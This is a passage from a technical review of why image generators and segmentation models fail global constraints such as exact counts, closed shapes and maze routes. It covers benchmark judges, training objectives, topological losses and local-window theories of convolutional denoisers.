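Coverage is the share of the correct route that the model drew, and violation is the share of its drawing that lies off the route. If the route has 20 cells and the model draws 18 of them plus 2 wrong ones, coverage is 0.9, violation is 0.1 and the pass score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A pass score of 1 means an exact match, but any lower score can mean a broken path. A drawing that omits one cell in the middle of the route scores 0.95 but doesn't connect the start to the end. The published pass rates seem to count only complete solutions. Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, has an average coverage of 64% and an average violation of 48%, so its average pass score must be at least 16%, but its reported pass rate is 4.8%.

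Comparing a drawing with one known solution is fair only if the maze has a single route. Otherwise a valid path along a different route would fail.

Three people judged a sample of 50 images per task for each model, and the checker agreed with them 98% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because only about 5% of the images passed. A checker that failed every image would have agreed with people about 95% of the time.

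Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MathGen*, wrote scripts to check images generated for 420 mathematical drawing problems, such as plotting a function or placing items in the correct region of a set diagram. The scripts trace contours, find straight lines, read text and compare colours, and use an object detector for the counting problems. An image passes only if it meets every condition. The scripts' results matched human judgements 95.4% of the time.

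Writing such scripts is slow, so many researchers show the image to a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, and ask whether the image is correct. *ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human experts. Gemini agreed with the experts on 70.5% of verdicts about final images, and on 78.6% when it also had a reference answer. *UniGenBench++* (2025) reports 168 disagreements between people and a Gemini judge on 1,200 items, and 53% of those disagreements were about how objects combine or relate.

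These judges do worst on the strongest generators. Sam Abraham and colleagues measured how well several judges separate correct images from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges built on the older GPT-4o scored 0.80–0.92 on two open models' images, which often had missing or deformed objects. They scored 0.54–0.68 on images from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, because the typical error was subtle, such as left and right being swapped. The paper's own method, a detector followed by the logic solver, scored 0.88–0.98 across the four generators.

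GenOlympiad combines a vision-language model with a program. For a counting question, the model draws a box around each object that might qualify, then answers a question about each box, such as whether it contains a blue cap. The program counts the confirmed boxes. The model is not given the number of objects the prompt asked for, since that could bias the boxes it draws. Hu and colleagues compared this method with direct questioning on 117 hard questions. The same kind of model matched human answers on 68.4% of them when asked directly and on 91.5% when it marked its evidence first.

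The method takes a lot of compute, about 60 model calls per image. GenOlympiad leaves a task out of the score if the checking model cannot mark the evidence reliably. This happens more often with weaker generators, and some of their images are unreadable because they are bad, so the exclusions probably inflate those generators' scores.

### What judge errors do to a low pass rate

Suppose a judge accepts a share s of the correct images and a share f of the incorrect ones. If the true pass rate is p, the measured rate is:

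$$\text{measured} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

If the judge accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures, and the true pass rate is 5%, the measured pass rate is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 14%. Two-thirds of the images it accepts are failures, although it classifies 90% of all images correctly.

On 365 questions that people also answered, GenOlympiad's judge accepted 4 of 178 failures (2.2%) and rejected 13 of 187 successes (7%). The table compares that judge with the one in the example.

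| True pass rate | Accepts 95% of successes, 10% of failures | Accepts 93% of successes, 2.2% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 50% | 53% | 48% |

False acceptances matter most when pass rates are low, because there are more failures to accept by mistake. They also hide differences between models. With the looser judge, true pass rates of 1% and 5% are measured as 11% and 14%. An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the formula for p, but a small error in f can then change the estimate a lot. The open model FLUX.2 dev has a 3.5% pass rate on GenOlympiad, and if the false acceptance rate is 2.2%, more than half of those passes could be errors.

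### How current models do

Zhou and colleagues tested editing models on AMAZE mazes from 3 to 16 cells wide, without first training the models on mazes. GPT-Image-1 had the best pass rate on a single attempt, 5.4%. It often drew through walls, and 63% of what it drew lay off the route. Nano Banana Pro tended to draw lines all over the maze. Seedream-4.5 left the walls alone more often but rarely finished a path. AMAZE also has a puzzle that requires one queen in each row, column and coloured region, with no two queens touching. Nano Banana Pro solved 30% of these puzzles, and no other model solved more than 3% without training on them.

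*GenPuzzle* (2026) applies a similar test to newer image models. Seedream 5.0 Pro, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 score roughly 29 to 33 out of 100 on its three maze tracks, while Seedream 5.0 Pro reaches 96 on Sudoku. The judge is a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the maze scores are not comparable with AMAZE's pass rates.

GenOlympiad covers nine kinds of constraint. Its strict scores, in percent, include three image models and one language model that draws by writing code:

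| Kind of constraint | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | FLUX.2 dev | GPT-6 Astra, by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers and measurements | 17.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 40.8 |
| Consistency between distant parts | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 30.0 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| Results the model must work out | 38.1 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 58.4 |
| Text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 1.4 | 65.4 |
| Notation, such as circuits and music | 25.6 | 20.5 | 4.1 | 45.5 |
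| Physics | 13.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| Scenes that defy common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 3.6 | 38.4 |
| Overall | 23.9 | 14.9 | 3.5 | 40.5 |

These scores are low partly because Hu and colleagues ran five image models on the candidate prompts and dropped the ones that were too easy, so the table does not show how often models fail on ordinary requests. The scores are stable between runs. A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2.

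GPT-6 Astra writes a web page whose code draws the picture, rather than generating pixels directly, and it may search the web first. A program can draw exactly 37 sweets by repeating one instruction 37 times, which helps explain the model's lead on exact numbers. It still failed more than half of the exact-number tasks. Its pictures are also plainer. They scored 4.61 out of 10 on an automatic rating of visual appeal, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

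On the 350 MathGen problems with plain backgrounds, Nano Banana Pro passed 53.7%, GPT-Image-1.5 passed 39.1%, and FLUX-2, the best open model, passed 11.1%. Nano Banana Pro passed 48% of the counting problems and 42% of the set diagrams, which require items to be inside the correct closed outlines. GPT-Image-1.5 passed 56% of the counting problems but only 20% of the set diagrams.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote 70 MathGen problems as realistic scenes with the same numbers and conditions. Nano Banana Pro fell from 42.9% to 32.9% on the matched problems, and GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 38.6% to 18.6%. Part of the drop may come from the scripts, since it is harder for them to trace contours against a busy background. Seven of the 30 models improved, but each by only a few problems.

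Combining requirements lowers scores further. In LogicVal's scenes of simple solids, Nano Banana Pro satisfied one constraint plus a required number of objects in 85% of images. The rate fell to 48% with three constraints and 20% with six. If the constraints were independent, an 85% rate on each would give 61% and 38%. The sets with three and six constraints contain only 25 prompts each, so the 20% is five images. Many of GPT-Image-2's failures came from drawing the wrong number of objects, and its rate on single constraints rose from 58% to 83% when Sam Abraham and colleagues ignored the count.

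By contrast, GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that uses object detectors to check images of a few objects, has little room left to measure improvement. The best score was 0.61 when it came out, and recent models reach about 0.90. *EPIC* (2026) describes it as substantially saturated and reports an audit in which GPT-5.5 rated some images correct that GenEval's evaluator had marked wrong, so part of the remaining gap may come from evaluator errors. A high GenEval score, such as the 95% that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached after the extra training described earlier, doesn't show that a model can count to 37, because GenEval's prompts use far smaller numbers.

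In *EngiBench*, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) trained three generators to design beams and heat conductors under a limit on the total amount of material. That total cannot be checked from any small patch of a design. The diffusion model broke the limit in 99.8% of its beams and all of its heat conductors. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that tries to spot its fakes, broke it in 94% and 96%. A version of the GAN that received the limit as an input did best, breaking it in 68% and 75%. These were short demonstration runs, and a design slightly over the limit counts the same as one far over it. Some beams also had members that connected to nothing, which the material limit does not measure.

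### Why realism scores and preference rankings miss these failures

The most common realism score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. It then compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

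Here μ is the average of the features, Σ describes how they vary together, the subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the real and generated sets are more alike.

This formula does not include the prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for 36 sweets and half for 37, and a model always draws 37 for the first half and 36 for the second. The pictures are perfectly realistic and have the right mixture of counts, so the FID is as good as possible, yet the model fails every prompt. Even when wrong counts don't balance out like this, they have little effect on FID, because one sweet more or less barely changes the features.

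EngiBench reports an example using a different score for the similarity between generated and real designs. Of the three generators tested on heat conductors, the GAN that received the material limit produced the designs least similar to real ones, but it broke the limit least often.

CLIPScore converts the prompt and the image into vectors and measures how closely their directions match. In LogicVal, it averaged 0.22 both for images that satisfied the prompt and for images that violated it, and it distinguished the two groups no better than chance.

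Preference rankings come from websites where visitors choose the better of two images. A visitor who glances at two pictures of sweets has little reason to count them. Still, Hu and colleagues found that GenOlympiad scores correlate strongly with three such rankings, presumably because developers with better models tend to improve both appearance and accuracy. Nano Banana Pro is an exception, with the highest strict score of any image model they tested but only a middling place in all three rankings.

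## The case that the training objective is at fault

FID and preference rankings are used to evaluate a finished model. The training loss shapes the model, and it can be just as insensitive to a missing sweet or a gap in a fence. Those who blame the objective see this insensitivity as the main reason generators break global constraints. Such an error can ruin a picture but adds almost nothing to a loss summed over pixels, so training mostly reduces other errors.

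Hu and colleagues make this argument for segmentation, and the ring of 464 pixels illustrates it. Segmentation networks usually train on cross-entropy, which sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to each pixel's correct label. Suppose a network gives 0.9 to 462 of the ring's pixels and 0.4 to the two in the cut. Raising those two to 0.6 closes the ring at the usual threshold of 0.5 and lowers the loss by 2 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.8. Raising the other 462 from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the loss by about 5.1 but doesn't change the thresholded mask.

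The squared error that trains image generators behaves the same way. Suppose a greyscale image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, shows a fence with a gap of 20 by 20 pixels. If the predicted clean image is off by 0.5 throughout the gap, the gap adds 400 × 0.25 = 100 to the sum of squared errors. An error of 0.01 at every pixel, which no viewer would notice, adds 105.

Chongpermwattanapol, Damnernyut and Kanongchaiyos (2026), in *Topology-Aware Differentiable Triangle-Soup Reconstruction via Persistent Homology*, studied a method that builds a 3D surface out of loose triangles by comparing rendered views with photographs. The method often loses loops and enclosed cavities, and they tested whether the cause was its objective or a shortage of triangles where the topology was delicate. Steering triangles to those places helped with cavities, but an equally wide random spread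 helped almost as much, and no arrangement repaired the loops. They concluded that the fault lay in what the objective measures. This is good evidence for their setting, where the method adjusts the triangles directly without a trained network, but weaker evidence about image generators, where the network itself may fail.

### Three ways an objective can be wrong

People who say that the objective is at fault can mean three different things.

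The strongest claim is that the loss has the wrong optimum. A model that minimised it perfectly would still break the constraint, so more data and a larger network would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

A milder claim is that the training objective has the right optimum but gives only a weak signal about the constraint. A model at the optimum would meet the constraint, but breaking it can increase the loss very little. If so, more training should help slowly, and giving the constraint more weight in the objective should help faster.

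The remaining claim, blind selection, is that developers may choose between settings, models and saved versions of the same model using a measure that does not reflect whether outputs meet the constraint. They can then discard the better model even if training produced it.

### A road under the trees

Segmentation is a genuine case of the wrong optimum. Suppose an aerial photograph shows two parallel roads with trees between them. A link road joins them under the trees, and it may cross in any of three rows, with probability 1/3 each. The correct mask is one of these:

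```
# # # # #     # . . . #     # . . . #
# . . . #     # # # # #     # . . . #
# . . . #     # . . . #     # # # # #
```

All three masks have a single connected piece. The photograph gives no clue about which one is right, so the network has to find the prediction with the lowest expected loss. As *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) explains, cross-entropy has only one such prediction, the marginal probability of each pixel. That is the chance that the pixel is road, whatever the other pixels are. For a hidden pixel with predicted probability p, the expected loss is

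$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln p-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at p = 1/3. Thresholding at 1/2 then switches off all nine hidden pixels, and the output has two pieces although every possible truth has one.

A network that predicted 0.99 for the middle row and 0.01 for each of the other two would draw a connected road. Its expected loss per hidden column would be 6.2, compared with 1.9 for predicting 1/3 everywhere. Training therefore pushes the network away from every connected answer.

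*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) traces this to the assumption that the pixels' true labels are independent of one another, given the network's output. Summing cross-entropy over pixels is correct only if that assumption holds. It fails under the trees, where a single road pixel in the middle row determines the labels of the other eight.

The threshold of 1/2 is not the real culprit. *RankSEG* (2022) shows that a fixed threshold is the wrong choice for Dice, because the best one varies from image to image. But *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* (2022) finds that the best masks for Dice, like those for pixel accuracy, still come from thresholding the marginal probabilities. *On the Relaxation of Conditional Independence Assumption for Image Segmentation* (2026) corrects this for pixels whose labels depend on one another. In that case one has to rank the pixels by how much each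 adds to the expected Dice score, separately for every possible mask size. The correction makes no difference here, because all three truths have nine pixels. A mask that contains the six visible pixels and k hidden ones has an expected Dice score of

$$\frac{2\,(6+k/3)}{(6+k)+9}$$

The expected Dice score is 0.80 if the mask leaves the gap, 0.78 if it draws one link road and 0.75 if it fills in everything. If the trees hid seven columns instead of three, filling all 21 hidden pixels would score highest, at 0.65 against 0.64 for a single road. The mask with the best expected Dice score therefore either leaves a gap or fills the whole hidden area, and neither resembles any possible true mask.

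The problem arises only where the image is ambiguous. If the link road is clearly visible, the marginal probabilities are close to 0 and 1, and thresholding them gives a connected road. The wrong optimum therefore explains breaks under trees and in faint vessels, but not breaks in clearly visible structures.

One remedy is to stop reducing the answer to one number per pixel. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018) describes a network that samples a random code and turns it into a complete mask, so that each code gives one coherent possible answer. A perfect network of this kind would draw each of the three link roads under the trees a third of the time. Image generators already work this way, turning random noise into a complete picture.

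### The ideal denoiser

At first sight, generators should have the same problem as the segmentation network. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an average, taken over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, work out this ideal prediction for a finite training set. In the flow-matching notation used earlier, it is

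$$\hat{x}_0(x_t)=\sum_{\varphi}W_t(\varphi\mid x_t)\,\varphi,\qquad W_t(\varphi\mid x_t)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-(1-t)\varphi\|^2}{2t^2}\right)$$

The sum is over the training images φ. The weight W is the probability that the noisy image x_t came from φ, and it is larger for training images closer to x_t.

Suppose the training set consists of the three road masks in equal numbers. Take the mask with the middle road, blend in noise that happens to favour no row over another, and give the result to the ideal denoiser. It predicts these values for the hidden pixels:

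| Noise level t | Middle row | Each of the other rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At high noise the denoiser predicts the same grey blur as the segmentation network, but the sampler does not threshold it. Instead, it takes a small step towards the blur and calls the denoiser again. If the image is now slightly closer to one row, the weight of that row goes up, and the next step moves the image closer still. Kamb and Ganguli describe this as positive feedback, and it continues until the sample settles on a single training image.

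They also show that the process exactly reverses the noising, so a generator with the ideal denoiser returns the training images in their original proportions. It would draw each link road a third of the time and never leave a gap. The claim that the training objective has the wrong optimum is therefore true for segmentation but not for generators.

The ideal denoiser reproduces whatever the training set contains, so if half the pictures captioned "a closed fence" have an open gate, half the pictures it generates for that caption will too. This fault comes from the data, and changing only the loss function would not remove it.

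A denoiser that fully minimises its loss on a finite training set can only reproduce training images. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality must come from the network's failure to reach that optimum. A new picture of 37 sweets is therefore a departure from the optimum, so the optimum doesn't guarantee that its count is right. Whether the count is right depends on which errors remain after training. Those errors depend on both the loss and the network, for example on how much of the image the network uses to predict each pixel.

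### How weak the signal is

The objective's optimum is not wrong, so the case against the objective rests on its weak signal about global structure. The arithmetic about the gap in the fence supports this case, and so does the road example. At t = 0.9, the three rows are nearly equally likely whatever the noisy image shows. At very low noise, each pixel is clear enough to classify from its own value. Coordinating distant pixels therefore lowers the loss mainly at intermediate noise levels, but training is spread across the whole range.

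Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, go further and call the denoising objective incompatible with exact rules. They trained diffusion models on small synthetic pictures that obeyed a rule. In one task, a sun, the top of a pole and the tip of the pole's shadow lay on a straight line. The models almost never broke the rough version of a rule, such as the sun and the shadow being on opposite sides of the pole, but they often broke the exact version. Only ten of the images generated for the sun task came within 1% of the correct proportions.

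Han and colleagues' proof uses a simplified image in which the sizes of two patches must add up to 1. The network in the proof has a separate set of neurons for each patch, so its prediction for one patch doesn't depend on the other. The proof shows that such a network can't make the two sizes add up to 1 and that an error always remains. But Han and colleagues also derive the correct answer to the denoising problem, and that answer satisfies the constraint. With a network that takes in both patches at once, the same loss would have its minimum in the right place. The theorem therefore shows a limit of that particular network and doesn't show that the loss has the wrong optimum.

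The experiments give more support to the weak-signal view, because they used ordinary networks that process the whole image. The pattern was the same with larger training sets, higher resolution and newer architectures. A shadow that is one pixel too long adds little to the training loss, whereas a shadow on the wrong side of the pole is unlike anything in the training data.

One of their results is evidence against blaming the objective. To steer the generator, they trained a classifier to separate images that obeyed the exact rule from images that obeyed only the rough one. On new images it was right 60–80% of the time. The classifier was trained only to make this distinction, so a low weight in the loss can't explain its errors. Some rules may be hard for a network to detect even when it is trained to do nothing else.

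### Blaming the noise

A related argument is that the noising process is at fault. Standard diffusion training adds Gaussian noise, which destroys holes and pieces regardless of their importance, and the denoiser then has to rebuild them. *PFlow-T* replaces the noise with a process that fills in holes one at a time, starting with the least persistent. The time t is the share of total persistence destroyed so far. If the two loops of an 8 have persistence 0.3 and 0.6, the smaller loop is solid at t = 1/3, the larger one is half filled at t = 2/3, and both are solid at t = 1. A network learns to recover the clean digit from any of these stages in a single call.

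Gaussian noise is added without regard to topology, which can make the constraint harder to learn. But by the ideal-denoiser argument, a perfect denoiser would still reverse the noise exactly and restore every hole.

When asked for two holes, PFlow-T produced them in 84.8% of digits, and the conventional diffusion model in the same test never did. The test shows that a network can hollow out blobs in the right places, but it doesn't separate the effect of the noising process from the effect of extra information. PFlow-T's starting picture comes from a real image and contains a solid blob wherever a hole belongs, so the input already shows how many holes to draw and where. The conventional model started from random noise and mostly drew wispy strokes that didn't close, which suggests that it hadn't learned to draw the digits well. The test also covered only the digits 0, 1 and 8.

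PFlow-T still needed a change to its loss. Most of a digit image is black, so a network can get a fairly low squared error by predicting a blank image. To prevent this, the loss weights bright pixels five times as heavily as dark ones.

### Choosing models with a blind measure

A loss that targets global structure can lose its benefit if the metric used to decide when to stop training ignores that structure. Clough, Byrne and colleagues (2019), in *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology*, trained networks to outline the heart muscle, which forms a ring in their scans. They stopped training when the Dice score on 100 held-out scans had not improved in five successive checks. Dice can level off while the network is still learning to close its rings, so this rule may stop training too early.

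Choosing a network by its Dice score can mean picking the one that makes more topological errors. In one of their comparisons, a rival method that trained on its own predictions had a Dice score of 87.2 and got the topology right in 89.8% of scans. The network with the topological loss had a lower Dice score, 86.8, but got the topology right in 93.6%.

Chongpermwattanapol and colleagues found something similar with 3D shapes. They built three pairs, each with a correct surface and a broken one at the same average distance from the true shape. A stricter distance measure, which uses nearly the largest deviation instead of the average, rated the broken surface as better in two of the three pairs. FID has the same defect when used to evaluate generators, as the example with 36 and 37 sweets showed.

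### Soft skeletons

Topology-preserving losses are the main remedy for the wrong optimum and the weak signal. They are designed to penalize a broken connection heavily, even when it covers only a few pixels.

The clDice score compares centre lines, but the usual thinning programs find these by deleting pixels one at a time, and a network can't learn from a sequence of yes-or-no deletions. Shit and colleagues replace the deletions with two smooth operations. Min-pooling gives each pixel the smallest value in its neighbourhood, which removes a layer from every shape. Max-pooling gives it the largest value, which adds a layer. Min-pooling followed by max-pooling restores thick shapes but erases thin ones, so subtracting the result from the original leaves only the thin parts.

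A bar three pixels thick survives both operations in the first round, so the subtraction leaves nothing. The program then shaves one layer off the bar, which leaves a line one pixel thick along its middle. In the next round the two operations erase this line, so the subtraction recovers it and the program adds it to the skeleton. The number of rounds must be at least the radius, in pixels, of the widest structure. Shit and colleagues used between 5 and 25 rounds.

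With soft skeletons for the prediction and the correct mask, the program computes the two clDice ratios by multiplying pixel values where the original formula counts shared pixels. The training loss mixes the result with an ordinary Dice term:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)(1-\text{softDice})+\alpha\,(1-\text{softclDice})$$

Shit and colleagues keep α at or below 0.5, because the aim is to produce full masks and not just centre lines.

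This loss gives thin vessels much more weight than plain Dice does, because clDice ignores width. A short gap still raises the loss only slightly, just as it only slightly lowered the clDice score of ring A.

Soft-clDice also leaves the optimum in the road example unchanged. Lines one pixel thick are their own skeletons, so clDice equals Dice there, and the expected score is again 0.80 for leaving the gap and 0.78 for drawing one road. *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that soft-clDice takes a lot of graphics memory and that its effectiveness depends on a setting users have to tune.

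*Preserving instance continuity and length in segmentation through connectivity-aware loss computation* (2025) more directly targets the weak signal where a gap splits a line. It thresholds the prediction, finds the missing regions that touch at least two separate predicted pieces, and applies cross-entropy a second time to those regions. But this method would miss the single cut in ring A, because both ends of the cut belong to the same piece.

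### Losses built on persistent homology

Hu and colleagues add a term to the cross-entropy that compares the persistence diagram of the prediction with that of the correct mask:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}+\lambda\sum_{p}\left[(b_p-b_p^*)^2+(d_p-d_p^*)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the features p of the prediction. Each has a birth b and a death d, and the starred values are those of its match in the correct diagram. The whole term has weight λ.

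A network can learn from this loss because each birth and each death happens at the value of one pixel, called a critical pixel. For the hole in the small likelihood map earlier, these are the weak pixel (0.4) and the middle pixel (0.1), whose correct values are 1 and 0. Before multiplying by λ, the slope of the loss is therefore 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2 at the weak pixel and 2 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.2 at the middle pixel. A training step raises the weak pixel and lowers the middle pixel, and both changes make the hole more distinct.

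With cross-entropy averaged over the image, the slope at the weak pixel is −2.5 divided by the number of pixels, or −0.00025 in an image of 10,000 pixels. The topological slope stays at −1.2 regardless of image size, which is the main appeal of these losses to people who think the signal is too weak.

In the road example, a persistence term can also move the optimum. The two visible roads merge only when the likelihood threshold falls to 1/3, so the second road appears as an extra piece that is not in the correct diagram. The loss removes an extra piece partly by raising the likelihood at the pixel where it joins the rest. If λ is large enough, the network will draw a connected link road. The road will still be in the wrong row two times out of three, because no loss function can supply information that is missing from the photograph.

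The correction is slow because at each step the term raises only the weakest pixel on the best available route, while a link road three pixels long needs all three above the threshold. *Persistence-based topological optimization* notes that each feature updates at most two values, which makes convergence slow and erratic. The survey describes several remedies, including averaging the slopes from nearby maps in which the pixels switch on in a slightly different order, moving a whole group of values together, and spreading each correction smoothly to neighbouring values.

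Hu and colleagues train on patches of 65 by 65 pixels, partly because computing persistent homology is slow. Larger patches also contain many more features to pair, and wrong pairings become more common.

Clough and colleagues need no correct mask, only the correct Betti numbers. For each dimension k (0 for pieces, 1 for holes), they sort the features by length, which is the difference between birth and death, and use

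$$\mathcal{L}_k=\sum_{\ell\le\beta_k^*}\left(1-|b_\ell-d_\ell|^2\right)+\sum_{\ell>\beta_k^*}|b_\ell-d_\ell|^2$$

where β*ₖ is the desired number of features. The loss stretches the longest β*ₖ features towards length 1 and shrinks the rest towards 0. This version suits text prompts better, since "one closed fence" fixes the Betti numbers but no mask. It is also less specific. Clough and colleagues applied three different topological targets to the same corrupted picture of a 3. Each result had the requested number of pieces and holes, but some didn't look like a real digit.

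### When a feature is missing altogether

A persistence loss can strengthen a faint hole, but it may do nothing to create a missing one. If the weak pixel in the small map drops to 0.05, the middle pixel switches on first, and the map has no hole at any threshold. Hu and colleagues sum over the features of the prediction, so the missing hole adds no term to the loss. The slope strengthens from −1.2 to −1.6 as the weak pixel falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but it is zero once the pixel falls below 0.1.

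In Clough and colleagues' version, the slope with respect to a hole's length is −2 times that length. It is −0.6 for the hole in the small map and approaches zero as the hole disappears, so the pull is weakest on the faintest holes.

Chongpermwattanapol and colleagues prove that, in losses that pair features optimally, a target feature with no partner contributes only a constant, so the gradient does nothing to create it. Their fix, recruitment, assigns each missing target feature to the closest unpaired feature in the current diagram, including features so faint that the pairing step normally ignores them as noise. Closeness is measured by birth and death values, not position, so the recruited feature may lie in the wrong part of the object.

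Most researchers avoid the problem by starting from a reasonable prediction. Clough and colleagues first train with an ordinary pixel loss, then add the topological term. They warn that this may still fail if the initial prediction is too far off. If the output contains two large pieces where there should be one, the topological loss doesn't indicate which to keep.

These losses are also harder to apply to generators than to segmentation models, because a persistence term would have to act on the denoiser's prediction of the clean image, and at high noise the correct prediction is a blur. In the road example, the ideal denoiser gives about 1/3 to every hidden pixel at t = 0.9, and a topological term would count that as a broken road. Training the network to predict a single row at that stage would move it away from the correct prediction. The term makes sense only at lower noise, after the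 arrangement is largely fixed, and by then the number of sweets or the course of a path may be hard to change.

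## The case that the model lacks the capability

The correct distribution minimizes the denoising loss, so a generator that draws a gap in a fence has not reached the minimum. One explanation is that the loss rewards closing the gap too weakly. The rival explanation is that the network could not close it reliably under any loss. People who hold this view disagree about why. Some think the network bases each part of the picture on too small a region. Others think it does too little computation per image, or that the set of valid pictures is too small or scattered for a smooth function to hit.

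### Detectors that see only a small region

The oldest version of the argument is about machines that classify pictures rather than generate them. One type of perceptron that Minsky and Papert (1969) studied in *Perceptrons* has many detectors, each of which takes input from a region of the picture no wider than a fixed diameter and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

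This machine can do more than the sliding-window inspector, who rejects a picture if any one view looks wrong. Suppose the sweets don't touch and each fits inside a detector's region. If each position has a detector that outputs 1 when a sweet is centred there and 0 otherwise, the outputs add up to the number of sweets. Two thresholds on this total, one between 36 and 37 and the other between 37 and 38, can then check that there are exactly 37.

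Connectedness is different. Minsky and Papert prove that no perceptron of this kind can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof needs four figures, drawn here after the description in *Hiding Figures*, a web page about the theorem:

```
   X00         X10         X01         X11
#########   #########   #########   #########
#.......#   ........#   #........   .........
#########   #########   #########   #########
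.........   #........   ........#   #.......#
#########   #########   #########   #########
```

Each figure has three long bars. Short links at the left and right ends each join the middle bar to either the top bar (0) or the bottom bar (1). X10 and X01 are connected. X00 and X11 each consist of a ring and a separate bar. The bars are several times longer than the widest detector, so no detector can cover both ends.

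Suppose the threshold is 0 and X00 scores −1, which is correctly a "no". Moving the left link turns X00 into X10, which needs a "yes", so the move has to add more than 1 to the score. Moving the right link instead gives X01, which also needs a "yes", so that move has to add more than 1 too. Say each move adds 2. Moving both links gives X11. The detectors at the left end get the same input as in X10, and those at the right end get the same input as in X01, so the score is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and the perceptron wrongly classifies X11 as connected. Other weights don't help, because the scores of X10 and X01 always add up to the same total as those of X00 and X11.

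The theorem shows that no single set of weights works for all four figures. *Hiding Figures* points out that a detector in the right place can still distinguish any two of them.

Minsky and Papert's theorem applies only in a limited way to modern networks, because their machine adds up its evidence only once. The flood fill that tests whether a fence is closed looks only at neighbouring pixels, but it gives the right answer because it repeats, starting each round from the result of the last. The theorem matters for a denoiser only if each part of the picture depends on a small region.

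### A picture assembled from local matches

Kamb and Ganguli's theory describes generators that work in this way. Its subject is convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position, so that the output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. The ideal denoiser described earlier compares the whole noisy image with every training image. Kamb and Ganguli work out the best possible prediction for a denoiser that can see only a window around each pixel. In the flow-matching notation, the prediction at pixel p is

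$$\hat{x}_0(x_t)[p]=\sum_{\varphi}W\,\varphi[p],\qquad W\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t[\Omega_p]-(1-t)\,\varphi[\Omega_p]\|^2}{2t^2}\right)$$

where Ω_p is the window around p. In words, the formula compares the window with the same window in each training image, gives more weight to the images that match better, and averages their values at p. Kamb and Ganguli call a sampler that uses this rule a local score machine. (The score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and it carries the same information as the denoiser's prediction.) In a second version, the window can match a patch from anywhere in a training image, because a convolutional filter treats all positions alike.

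The ideal denoiser reproduces one training image, but the local machine can match different training images in different places, so it produces mosaics. Suppose every training picture has 37 sweets. One has 20 in its left half and 17 in its right, and another has 15 and 22. A mosaic of the first picture's left half and the second's right half has 42 sweets, although each small region resembles a training picture.

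Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, the machine generates patchworks in which every pixel has the majority colour of the block around it. These patchworks would fail a check of every 3 by 3 block against the training images, because no training image has both colours in one block. A local generator can therefore break even a local constraint, since its rule finds the nearest training patch and doesn't require an exact match.

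To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the machine and trained convolutional models the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The machine needs no training of its own, and the only setting they took from the trained networks was the window size at each noise level. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for. The median r² was about 0.95 for the best-matched network on each of four sets of small images, of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces.

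The theory also explains some miscounts. The trained models drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the local machine made the same mistakes from the same noise. The window is wide at high noise and shrinks during sampling to less than about five pixels once t falls below 0.3. From then on, the calculation for one sleeve does not depend on how many sleeves exist elsewhere. The evidence is a set of matched examples. The r² values add little, because an extra sleeve covers few pixels and hardly lowers r².

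One of Kamb and Ganguli's results weakens the case that this is a limit of the network. They tested two designs. In their ResNet, the output at a pixel can depend on at most a 17-by-17 region of a 32-by-32 image. Their U-Net shrinks the image and enlarges it again inside the network, so a single output can depend on the entire image. On faces, where eyes and mouths appear in predictable places, the U-Net used each pixel's position in the image. On digits, clothes and objects it mostly didn't, although its design allowed it. The U-Net's reliance on small regions therefore came at least partly from training, as the weak-signal explanation predicts.

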